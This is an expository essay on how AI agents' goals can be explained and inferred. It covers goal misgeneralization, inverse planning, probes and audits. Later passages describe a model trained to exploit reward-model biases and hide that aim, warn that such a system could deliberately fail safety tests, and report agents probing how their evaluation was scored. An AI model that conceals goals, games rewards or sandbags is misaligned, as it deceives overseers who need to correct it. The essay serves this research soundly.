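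Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. Software generated varied levels, so memorising one route would not have helped, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

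A success rate can hide this failure because the coin often lies in the agent's path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper considers it plausible that even this difference of 3.63 percentage points came from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

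Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply heading right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A developer could therefore infer "get the coin" from the reward function, "reach the wall" from the critic and "go right" from the behaviour.

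The reward function was correct, and the CoinRun agent did badly on the same reward it had trained with. This failure differs from reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as an agent doing well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one.

The cause lies in what training can transmit. Call the actual reward function *R*<sub>coin</sub>, and imagine another, *R*<sub>right</sub>, that pays 10 for reaching the right-hand end. Because the coin was always there, the two agree (near enough) at every training step:

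$$R_{\text{coin}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=R_{\text{right}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The agent receives only these numbers, so if the developers had used the other reward function with the same random choices, they would have got the same agent. Its goal therefore can't depend on which of the two they wrote. It depends on which pattern the network learns more easily, and in CoinRun that seems to have been "go right". So someone can know the whole reward function without knowing the agent's goal, and be wrong about what the agent will do when the coin moves.

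Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the danger remains if such levels are rare enough. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always misses it there loses only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 of its average reward, so maximising the average does little to correct this. The paper proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. In a level with a misplaced coin, that gap is the full 10, however rare the level. The paper also proves that a policy close to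 the optimum by this standard is robust to goal misgeneralisation. A real training run may not get that close, and developers still have to include some levels with the coin out of place, which they may not do if it never occurs to them that the agent might be heading right.

They also can't easily guess which goal an agent will pick up instead. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found instead that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with a single target and most with two in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

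Brown and Young's agents behaved consistently enough that giving each object a single score per agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores. But preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target did not have. When two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. A developer who knows only the latest reward function is therefore missing part of what determines the goal. The mazes were deliberately simple, and the size of such effects in larger systems is an open question.

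This affects Dazeley and colleagues' suggestion that developers can include the preset goal in explanations for uninformed users. Suppose developers trained the delivery robot in a building where every desk stood at the end of a corridor. In a new building, it rolls past a woman's desk halfway along a corridor and stops at the far wall. Its screen reads "Delivering your parcel to your desk", which the developers wrote in good faith. This misdescribes what the robot is doing and leads her to look for the wrong fault, such as an incorrect address.

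She would have been better off with no explanation. She was unsure of the robot's goal before reading the screen, and now she is certain of the wrong one. The entropy formula would count this as an improvement because it measures how certain people are, not whether they are right. An honest explanation would have to give the goal the robot pursues and the conditions in which somebody has tested it. People who test the robot in unfamiliar buildings, or who use methods to infer its goal from its behaviour and network, can supply this information.

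### Whether a pursued goal is only a description

A sceptic could reply that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right, and that "pursued goal" is just an observer's name for the pattern. Langosco and colleagues accept that more than one goal might fit the behaviour in their experiments, and say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible one exists.

They do offer a way to separate goals from mere habits. For a recorded path τ, they compare two probabilities:

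$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, averaged over the possible reward functions. The second is the path's probability if it came from a "device", a policy *d* that isn't optimising anything. The weights η express how plausible each candidate was beforehand. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if the first probability is higher on average and the reward in the new situation is low.

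In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that kept walking to the target's old location. It assigned only 0.0674 to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The test therefore gives the sceptic's distinction some substance, although the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also points out that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward. For example, getting the coin in 59.13% of levels looks low only when compared with the baseline.

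A pursued goal is a description, but it is still useful if it predicts behaviour correctly, which is all Dennett's intentional stance requires. However, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such predictions have limits. In one of their examples, an observer has watched a medical system choose between two treatments and knows what the system maximises. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the world fit everything the observer has seen. In one, the first treatment scores 0.2 on average for these patients and the second scores 0.8. In the other, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.4. The observer can't tell which model the system uses, so even knowing its goal completely isn't enough to predict its choice.

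These results support modest claims about the goals an agent pursues, provided each claim states the situations in which it holds. They don't justify using the specified goal to explain the agent's behaviour. Even as a description of behaviour, "It is going for the coin" is inaccurate for an agent that runs past coins.

### A false account from the system itself

If the developers wrote the text on the robot's screen, an error in it is their mistake or deception. The fourth case arises when the system writes the explanation itself, as an agent built on a language model can. Dazeley and colleagues list deceptive explanations as a separate research area.

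An agent can give a false account of its goal without intending to deceive. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model was instructed to walk to a goal square in a grid. Some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and in 67.3% of runs where two routes were equally short and one of them had a key. The researchers did not ask the model to explain itself, but an explanation based on its instructions would mention only the goal square and leave out whatever led it to pick up the key.

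Deliberate concealment would be harder to detect. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong internal goals could still behave well when doing so served those goals, or could fail a safety test on purpose. Its observed behaviour would then support its false account, so they also read information directly from the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the model's position and the goal's location, and found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

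In this case, the explainee needs evidence other than the system's own statement. A user in a corridor can't get it herself, so she depends on people with access to the network, such as auditors of models trained to conceal a goal. She is also less likely to ask them than the cleaner was to ask the receptionist. The cleaner knew she didn't know what the robot was for, but someone who has heard a fluent and plausible answer believes she already knows.

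## Inferring a hidden goal from behaviour and from the network

Dazeley and colleagues assume that a person can learn an agent's hidden goal by watching the agent for a while. The cleaner on the night shift could not learn it this way, because the cautious robot and the urgent robot behave alike in empty corridors. She would have a better chance on the day shift, when the left-hand corridor is crowded. How much better depends on what she already knows about the robot, and we can calculate it in a simple case.

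### Reasoning backwards from a choice

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can reverse this by listing the goals an agent might have, working out what an agent with each goal would do, and finding the goal that best fits what the agent did. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called this inverse planning and used it to model how people understand each other's actions.

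The observer needs a rule that connects goals to actions. If she assumed that the robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value, a single mistake by the robot would make her reject its true goal for good. The softmax rule avoids this by making better actions more likely while leaving worse ones possible:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q<sub>g</sub>(s, a)* is the Q-value of action *a* for an agent with goal *g*. The softmax coefficient β describes how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β at 0 it chooses at random, and with a large β it almost never chooses the worse action. Bayes' rule then converts the probability of the action given the goal into the probability of the goal given the action:

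$$P(g\mid s,a)=\frac{P(a\mid s,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(a\mid s,g')\,P(g')}$$

*P(g)* is the prior, the probability that the observer gave the goal before she saw anything.

At the junction, the urgent robot has Q-values of 6.75 for left and 5.75 for right. With β at 1, it turns left with a probability of about 0.73. The cautious robot has Q-values of 3 and 5, so it turns left with a probability of about 0.12. Suppose the cleaner thinks the two goals are equally likely and sees the robot turn left. The equal priors cancel, and the probability that the robot is urgent becomes 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. After a second, independent left turn, it rises to about 0.97. Her uncertainty about the goal falls from one bit to 0.58 bits after the first turn and 0.17 bits after the second.

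This works only if the two turns are independent. If the robot's network always gives the same output for the same input, she learns nothing new from seeing it make the same turn in the same conditions. She needs a different crowd, or some other change that could make the robot choose differently.

In this example, Dazeley and colleagues are right that watching is enough. But the cleaner already knew that the robot had one of two goals, how an agent with each goal would value each corridor, and how reliably the robot acted on those values.

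Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, is to find a reward function that explains a record of behaviour, without starting from a short list of possible goals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) distinguishes this from goal recognition, which uses part of a recorded path to pick one goal from a finite set of candidates. Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs complete paths and a known model of how the environment responds. Early methods assumed that the agent behaved optimally. Brian Ziebart and colleagues relaxed this assumption in 2008 with a method that, like softmax, treats behaviour as partly random.

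The same calculation can estimate how an agent weighs several objectives. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave language models short stories in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The story gives the expert's real opinion in stars, from one to five, and the model picks what the expert would say from eight options. The researchers assumed that speakers choose by softmax over a weighted sum of three utilities:

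$$U_{\text{total}}=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first utility is high when the words convey the true opinion, and the second when they please the listener. The third is high when the words make the speaker seem to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Starting from a uniform prior, the researchers used Bayes' rule to find which weights best explained each model's answers.

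In some runs, they partly checked the method by prompting the models to be informative or to be kind. The inferred weights shifted in the expected direction, and more sharply than for people given the same goals. On answers not used for fitting, the inferred weights gave a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, however, and if a model had a fourth motive, the method would still return weights for only the three utilities it starts with.

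### Goals that watching cannot separate

The cleaner's calculation also changes if she left a goal off her list. Suppose the robot might be thrifty, meaning that its first priority is saving battery charge. The short corridor uses less charge, so the thrifty robot's Q-values at the junction are 4 for left and 3 for right. These values differ from the urgent robot's, but the gap between them is the same. Softmax depends only on that gap, so both robots are equally likely to turn left.

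| Goal | Probability of turning left | Probability of the goal after one left turn | After two left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Urgent | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Thrifty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

If the three goals start with equal priors, seeing more left turns pushes the probability of the cautious goal towards zero, but neither of the other two can rise above one half. Even after a thousand sightings at this junction, the cleaner would still have a full bit of uncertainty. To tell the two remaining goals apart, she needs to watch the robot somewhere the fastest route uses more charge than a slower one, such as at a steep ramp. If the building has no such place, both goals predict the robot's behaviour there equally well, and her uncertainty will matter only if somebody moves the robot or changes the building.

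Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem on a larger scale, because infinitely many reward functions fit any behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so any behaviour is optimal under it. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so an observer can't tell whether an agent has strong preferences and chooses unreliably or has weaker preferences and chooses more reliably.

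A further change is harder to spot. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), and add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to the next state *s′*. Along any path these additions cancel one another except for the first term, so every Q-value in state *s* falls by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

If Φ is 2 at the junction, the cautious robot's Q-values of 3 and 5 become 1 and 3. The gap is still 2, so the robot behaves as before. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such additions leave the best policy unchanged regardless of how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions. This ambiguity is harmless for anyone who only wants to know the robot's goal, since both reward functions lead to the same behaviour even in a new building. Confusing the urgent robot with the thrifty one is more serious because they would behave differently at the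 first steep ramp.

An observer who can change an agent's surroundings is much better placed to infer its goal. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that behavioural experiments can in principle identify the goal if the observer can design environments and test the agent in each one. The result also requires that the observer can see everything relevant, that the agent maximises its utility perfectly, and that it generalises perfectly to every new environment. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Someone who merely shares a corridor with a robot also can't change its surroundings to test it.

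### When the observer misjudges how reliable the agent is

We chose the coefficient β = 1 for the example. If the cleaner had assumed β = 0.1, one left turn would have raised the probability of the urgent goal from 0.5 to only 0.54. With β = 5, the same turn would have raised it above 0.9999. She can't observe the robot's β, and assuming the wrong value can cause worse errors than making her too hesitant or too sure.

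Suppose the robot is cautious but very erratic, with a true β of 0.1, so it turns left at the crowded junction about 45% of the time. The cleaner watches 100 trips and sees 45 left turns and 55 right turns, but she still assumes that β is 1. Under that assumption, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of "urgent" by about 6.1, because a reliable cautious robot would rarely turn left. Each right turn divides the odds by only about 3.3. After 100 trips, she puts the odds that the robot is urgent at more than twelve million to one, even though it turned right more often than left. Watching it for longer would make her more certain of the wrong goal.

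If she instead estimated β from the same record, the best cautious explanation would fit the 100 trips only slightly better than the best urgent one, at odds of about 1.6 to one, so she would rightly stay almost undecided. But estimating β wouldn't help if the robot's errors followed a pattern that the softmax rule can't describe.

Elhadad and colleagues give an example of such a pattern, in which a person leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, one starting north and the other east, but the person always starts north because that route goes through a park. One morning the person sets off east. An observer who assumes only that people take short routes can't tell which destination the person is heading for, but a neighbour who knows the person always takes the park route to the grocery will guess the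 workplace.

### Learning how an agent pursues each goal

GRAIL, a method by Elhadad and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each goal the agent might have. Its users first list these candidate goals and collect recordings of the agent pursuing each one. Each policy then learns to imitate the recordings for its goal, including any detours and habits. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the action that the agent took in each state. Two other versions train each policy to produce behaviour that a classifier can't distinguish from the recordings, and one of these also learns a reward function.

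When the agent sets off on a new journey, GRAIL takes the part of the path seen so far and asks each policy what it would have done at every step. It scores each goal by how closely the predictions match the agent's real actions:

$$S_g=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\lVert \pi_g(s_t)-a_t\right\rVert^2$$

The method selects the goal with the highest score. This requires no planning or further training, so it can run while the agent is still moving.

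To test GRAIL, the researchers turned the park example into a small grid with two goals, one in each corner of the eastern side. The simulated agent had a fixed favourite among the equally short routes to each corner. Given only the first 20–40% of a route, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time. GRAQL, an earlier method, learns Q-values for each goal and assumes, much as the cleaner did, that the agent follows them. Its F<sub>1</sub>-score, a measure of correct identification that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.3 and 0.5, which is no better than guessing between two goals. The start of the favoured route led equally well to both corners, so GRAQL's Q-values could not distinguish the two goals.

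A perfectly regular habit is easy to imitate, so the other tests are more informative. In one, the agent made pointless turns on the spot before each move. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57. GRAQL assumes an ideal agent, which works well when the agent is ideal. When the agent took shortest paths to one of two goals and the observer saw only the first 10%, GRAQL scored 0.80 and the best version of GRAIL 0.73.

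GRAIL needs recordings labelled with the right goal, so it is hard to use when nobody knows the goal. The company that owns the delivery robot could record urgent and cautious trips, but the cleaner could not. GRAIL also always picks a goal from its list, as Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody recorded a thrifty robot, GRAIL will label one urgent or cautious. The experiments used at most six goals in simulated settings whose rules did not change.

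### Checking a guessed goal against a record

A person who has watched an agent may have a guess about its goal but no labelled recordings. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check such guesses without access to the agent's reward function or network.

The person first records the agent and describes each moment with a few simple facts, such as "holding a parcel" or "next to the lift". Each combination of facts becomes a point in a graph. By counting what happened in the recording, the method estimates how often the agent was in each state, what it did there, and where it ended up. The person then writes down a suspected goal as an action in a certain kind of state, for example handing over a parcel when next to a desk. The researchers call this a desire, and its value in any state is the probability that the agent will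 go on to fulfil it:

$$I_d(s)=\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}(s,d)}P(\tau)\,P(a_d\mid s_\tau)$$

The sum covers every path τ from state *s* to a state *s<sub>τ</sub>* where the agent could fulfil the desire, and *a<sub>d</sub>* is the action that would fulfil it. Suppose the delivery robot goes from the junction to the lift on 70% of trips and hands over its parcel on 90% of those. On the other 30% it goes to its charger, and it hands over its parcel on 20% of those. Its value for delivery at the junction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

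The person also chooses a commitment threshold, the lowest value at which she will say that the agent intends to fulfil the desire. A higher threshold makes the explanations right more often but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. The method reports both the share of time for which it can name an intention and the share of named intentions that the agent fulfils.

The researchers tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in pots and deliver the soup. They guessed that the agents had three kinds of desire: to start a pot, to add onions to a pot already in use, and to serve soup. In one kitchen, with the threshold at 0.5, they could use the graph to identify an intention for one agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In a more cramped kitchen, they could identify an intention for the agents that specialised in serving only 15%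 of the time. Because the three desires left most of these agents' behaviour unexplained, the researchers suggest examining such stretches for desires that nobody has thought of.

*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is holding a dish in front of a finished pot. When a user asks what the agent intends to do, the method's answer is that it intends to serve soup, with a value of 0.505. When the user asks why the agent then uses the pot, the answer is that this raises the value by 0.08. The value starts so low because the agent's partner is near the plates and may be about to fetch one, and in nearly half the cases the agent leaves the serving to the partner. Every number comes from counted events, so a user can trace an answer back to the recording.

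These values measure what tends to happen after a state, though, which is not quite the same as what the agent is aiming at. If the delivery robot scrapes the lift door on 95% of its trips, its value for scraping the door is 0.95, and the method would report an intention to scrape it if someone proposed that as a desire. The Overcooked results contain a mild version of this problem. An agent that acted at random also seemed to fulfil its intentions reliably, because in a few states random actions eventually put an onion in a pot. The other measure showed the difference, since the agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states.

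The description of the states also matters. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) proposes checking it by using the graph to play the game in the agent's place. If the graph scores about as well as the agent, it has probably captured what matters for the task. For one Overcooked agent, their scores differed by about 61 points with the simplest description and about 7 with the most detailed one.

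A graph built from a record contains no information about actions the agent never took. If the robot has never turned back at the junction, the record can't be used to estimate what would happen if it did. A better method might fill such gaps, but only partly.

### What behaviour can tell about a new environment

Bellot and colleagues prove how much an ideal observer could predict about what an agent will do in a new environment. The agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They assume that the model is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent, a condition they call grounding. The observer sees the situations, the decisions and the resulting utility, and has examples of every decision, so she already knows what the agent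 is maximising.

The medical system that has to treat patients on a blood-pressure drug illustrates this limit. In the record, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. The second of the two treatments worked for all of them and the first for half, so they contribute 0.2 to the second treatment's average advantage across the whole population. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. The record is consistent with either treatment working for all of them and the other for none, so they could contribute anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The system's preference for the second treatment could therefore lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

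For a treatment that either works or fails, and with no further information about the patient, their theorem comes down to a simple condition. The observer can rule out a decision *d\** exactly when some other decision *d* satisfies

$$P_{d}(Y{=}1,z)-P_{d^*}(Y{=}1,z)\;>\;1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

where *Y* = 1 means that the treatment works and *z* is the condition that the new environment imposes. The left side is the advantage the observer has seen, and the right side is the share of cases in which she has not seen the condition at all. In the example, 0.2 is smaller than 0.6. If 90% of the recorded patients had been at the new blood pressure, any advantage above 0.1 would have been enough.

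Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range of goals it might have. But if the observer knows only that something has changed, and neither she nor the agent knows how, she can't rule out any decision, however long she has watched. Behaviour also can't reveal whether an agent considers its decisions fair, meaning that a person from another group would have fared equally well under the same decision.

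Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumption that matters most when the goal is hidden, which is that the medical system pursues the health marker doctors measure. Suppose the system instead pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that when the marker indicates health, the system's idea matches it at least 90% of the time. The lowest possible preference then drops from −0.4 to −0.64 for the second treatment and from −0.8 to −0.82 for the first. If she knows nothing about how the marker and the system's idea of health are related, both limits fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and she can't infer anything about the system's choice from the record.

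These worst-case results allow for every internal model that fits the record, including strange ones that training might never produce, so an observer will often guess better than the bounds suggest. Bellot and colleagues show that extra assumptions about causes can also narrow the range. But to guarantee that a robot will not do something dangerous in a new building, an observer can't simply assume that its internal model isn't one of the strange ones, which is a good reason to look inside the agent.

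### Looking inside the network

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers often train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. If a probe can predict a lift's position from the activations of a robot's network, the activations contain information about it.

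Arghal and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour in their grid experiment. The language model, GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. It chose fewer optimal steps as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than, for example, tending to move right.

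The researchers then recorded activations just before and after the model's written reasoning. From the earlier recordings, a probe mapped the squares of an 11-by-11 grid with 75.7% accuracy. It tended to label several squares around the true goal as the goal, but its single best guess was on average less than two squares away, even on the largest grids. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the maps dropped from about 75% to 60%. A separate probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Sequences of five moves were much harder to predict, with at most 7.3% correct, although random guessing would get only 0.1%.

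When the model steps away from the goal, it may be pursuing something else or may be wrong about where the goal is. The recovered maps offer a way to tell which, and behaviour alone does not. Among steps that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the map recovered from the model's activations. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. However, 82.5% of all the model's steps were optimal on the recovered maps, compared with about 87% on the real grid. This weakens the evidence, because maps that accurately showed what the model acted on should fit its steps at least as well as the real grid does. The researchers suggest that limiting each map to a single goal square discards the model's uncertainty, and the fit did improve when they allowed several candidate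 squares.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. The goal square was in the model's prompt, so we would expect its activations to contain some trace of it. A linear probe reached only 39.1%, compared with 75.7% for the more powerful one. The network might store the map in a complicated form, or the stronger probe might be piecing the map together itself. For the predicted moves, Arghal and colleagues checked whether the probe was solving the maze itself by varying its size. If it had been, larger probes should have done consistently better, and they did not.

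A probe also doesn't show which of the things it detects is the goal. A probe on the delivery robot might recover the positions of the desk, the charger and the crowd without showing that the robot heads for the desk, occasionally visits the charger and avoids the crowd. To find out which information guides the robot's behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its actions change. Arghal and colleagues tried this with their model by inserting activations from a grid in which the agent or goal had been moved. Changing a single layer had no effect, and the model's choices shifted only when they changed every layer at once. They call these experiments preliminary and the causal link an open challenge.

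Thomas Bush and colleagues got further with a smaller network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get one stuck. Before the agent moved, linear probes recovered the squares it would cross and the directions in which it would push the boxes. The researchers could also make the agent carry out a different plan by altering its activations to represent that plan. The agent had learned by a model-free method, which Dazeley and colleagues associate with habits. So the training method alone doesn't show whether an agent looks ahead, and an explanation of the form "it did this in order to reach that" may describe something that happens inside the network.

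### Audits of planted goals

A system's plan for its next few moves is easier to check than a goal it conceals, because the moves soon follow. To test methods for finding concealed goals, researchers can plant a goal in a model and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of the biases, and it also exploited others that this training had left out. This suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than just the particular behaviours it was trained on.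 The researchers also trained it not to reveal that aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the planted goal was. The three teams with access to the network and its training data found the goal. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour with unusual prompts, and examined its activations. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the comparison is weak evidence about how much access auditors need, but it fits the limits on learning from behaviour alone. The successful teams also had an advantage that others may lack, because the training data contained documents related to the planted goal. Someone investigating why the CoinRun agent heads right would have no such documents to find.

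Anthropic researchers later automated such investigations in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An AI agent working alone uncovered the planted goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

Outside such exercises, there is no planted goal to check an inference against. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the OpenAI agents involved in that summer's Hugging Face incident seemed mainly motivated to understand how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

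## Adding the goal and the expected outcome to an explanation

Auditors have to infer an agent's goal because they only see the finished agent. Developers know which goal they specified and can decide what the agent records while it learns, so they can include both the goal and the recorded information in explanations for users. The methods range from adding a few sentences of text to changing how the agent is trained.

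### Writing the goal into the text

Suppose the delivery robot turns away from the crowded corridor and its screen reads:

> Turned right because the left corridor was crowded.

A woman who thinks her parcel is urgent would still be puzzled. The developers could write this instead:

> Our engineers trained this robot to deliver parcels without bumping into people, even if that makes a delivery two minutes late. It turned right because its camera detected eleven people in the left corridor. We have tested it in this building and two others like it.

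The first sentence gives the goal, including the trade-off that the cleaner on the night shift could never observe. The second connects the turn to the goal, and the third states where the developers have evidence for their claims. Only the second sentence changes from one action to the next, so including the other two adds almost no work.

"Trained to" is safer than "wants to" because developers know what they trained an agent to do but may be wrong about the goal it pursues. When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, "It wants the coin" would be false, but "We trained this agent to get the coin" is still true, and a reader who sees the agent miss the coin can conclude that the training went wrong. Yau and colleagues warn that attributing the wrong intention to an agent could lead people to make harmful corrections or, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable. They were writing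 about explanations that a program computes from the agent's training, but the warning applies even more to an explanation written by a developer, since nothing connects that explanation to the agent's computations.

Even with the safer wording, many readers will take "trained to avoid people" to mean "avoids people", so the sentence about testing matters. Fixed text also can't show how much better the right turn was than the left one, and the developers need a number for each action to show that.

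### The probability of reaching the goal

Q-values are numbers for each action, but they mean little to a person who doesn't know the reward function. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing them with the probability that the agent will complete its task. A robot would then justify a left turn by its 73.6% chance of reaching the goal, rather than by a Q-value of −0.181. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies an earlier version of this work under "expected outcomes", methods that explain an action by what the agent expects to follow from it.

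Cruz and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the probability. The memory-based estimator keeps a list of every action the agent takes in every state. If *T<sub>t</sub>* counts how often the agent took action *a* in state *s*, and *T<sub>s</sub>* counts how many of those times belonged to an attempt that succeeded, then

$$P_s(s,a)=\frac{T_s(s,a)}{T_t(s,a)}$$

This is easy to understand, but the list grows with the number and length of the attempts. The learning-based estimator needs only one extra table, the same size as the table of Q-values, which the agent updates after each step:

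$$P_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(\varphi+P_{\text{next}})$$

*P*<sub>old</sub> and *P*<sub>new</sub> are the entry for the present state and action before and after the update, and *P*<sub>next</sub> is the entry for the next state and action. The success flag φ is 1 at the step that completes the task and 0 at every other step. With no discount factor, φ sums to 1 over a successful attempt and 0 over a failed one, so the expected total is the probability of success. Suppose the table holds 0.6 for the robot's present state and action and 0.8 for the next state and action. With a learning rate of 0.3, the update raises the 0.6 to 0.66.

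The introspection-based estimator needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-value directly. If the agent receives a single reward *R<sup>T</sup>* at the end, a Q-value is roughly that reward multiplied by the discount factor once per remaining step, so its size indicates how many steps remain. Cruz and colleagues turn this distance into a probability with a logarithm:

$$\hat P_s\approx(1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T}+1\right)$$

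Here σ is the chance that an action doesn't have its intended effect. The method replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

The researchers compared the three methods in a simulation of a robot crossing a floor of six rooms. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5 by either of two symmetrical paths. In every room it can go through the left door, go through the right door or stay. Each of the four rooms in between also has an exit from the floor, and the attempt fails if the robot takes it. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the table and -1 for leaving the floor. The researchers trained 20 agents for 300 attempts each and averaged the results. After 50 attempts, the memory-based estimates of the chance of success from the first room were 48.09% for going left, 70.46% for going right and 64.24% for staying, so the robot could say that it went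 right because that gave it the best chance of success.

The table gives the mean squared error of the other two estimators, measured against the memory-based estimates. For comparison, the researchers also measured the error after adding random noise to the memory-based estimates.

| Setting | Action | Learning-based | Introspection-based | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions always work | Left | 0.0117 | 0.0095 | 0.0187 |
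| | Right | 0.0110 | 0.0065 | 0.0245 |
| | Stay | 0.0178 | 0.0083 | 0.0226 |
| Actions work 90% of the time | Left | 0.0153 | 0.0058 | 0.0271 |
| | Right | 0.0171 | 0.0068 | 0.0166 |
| | Stay | 0.0161 | 0.0045 | 0.0218 |

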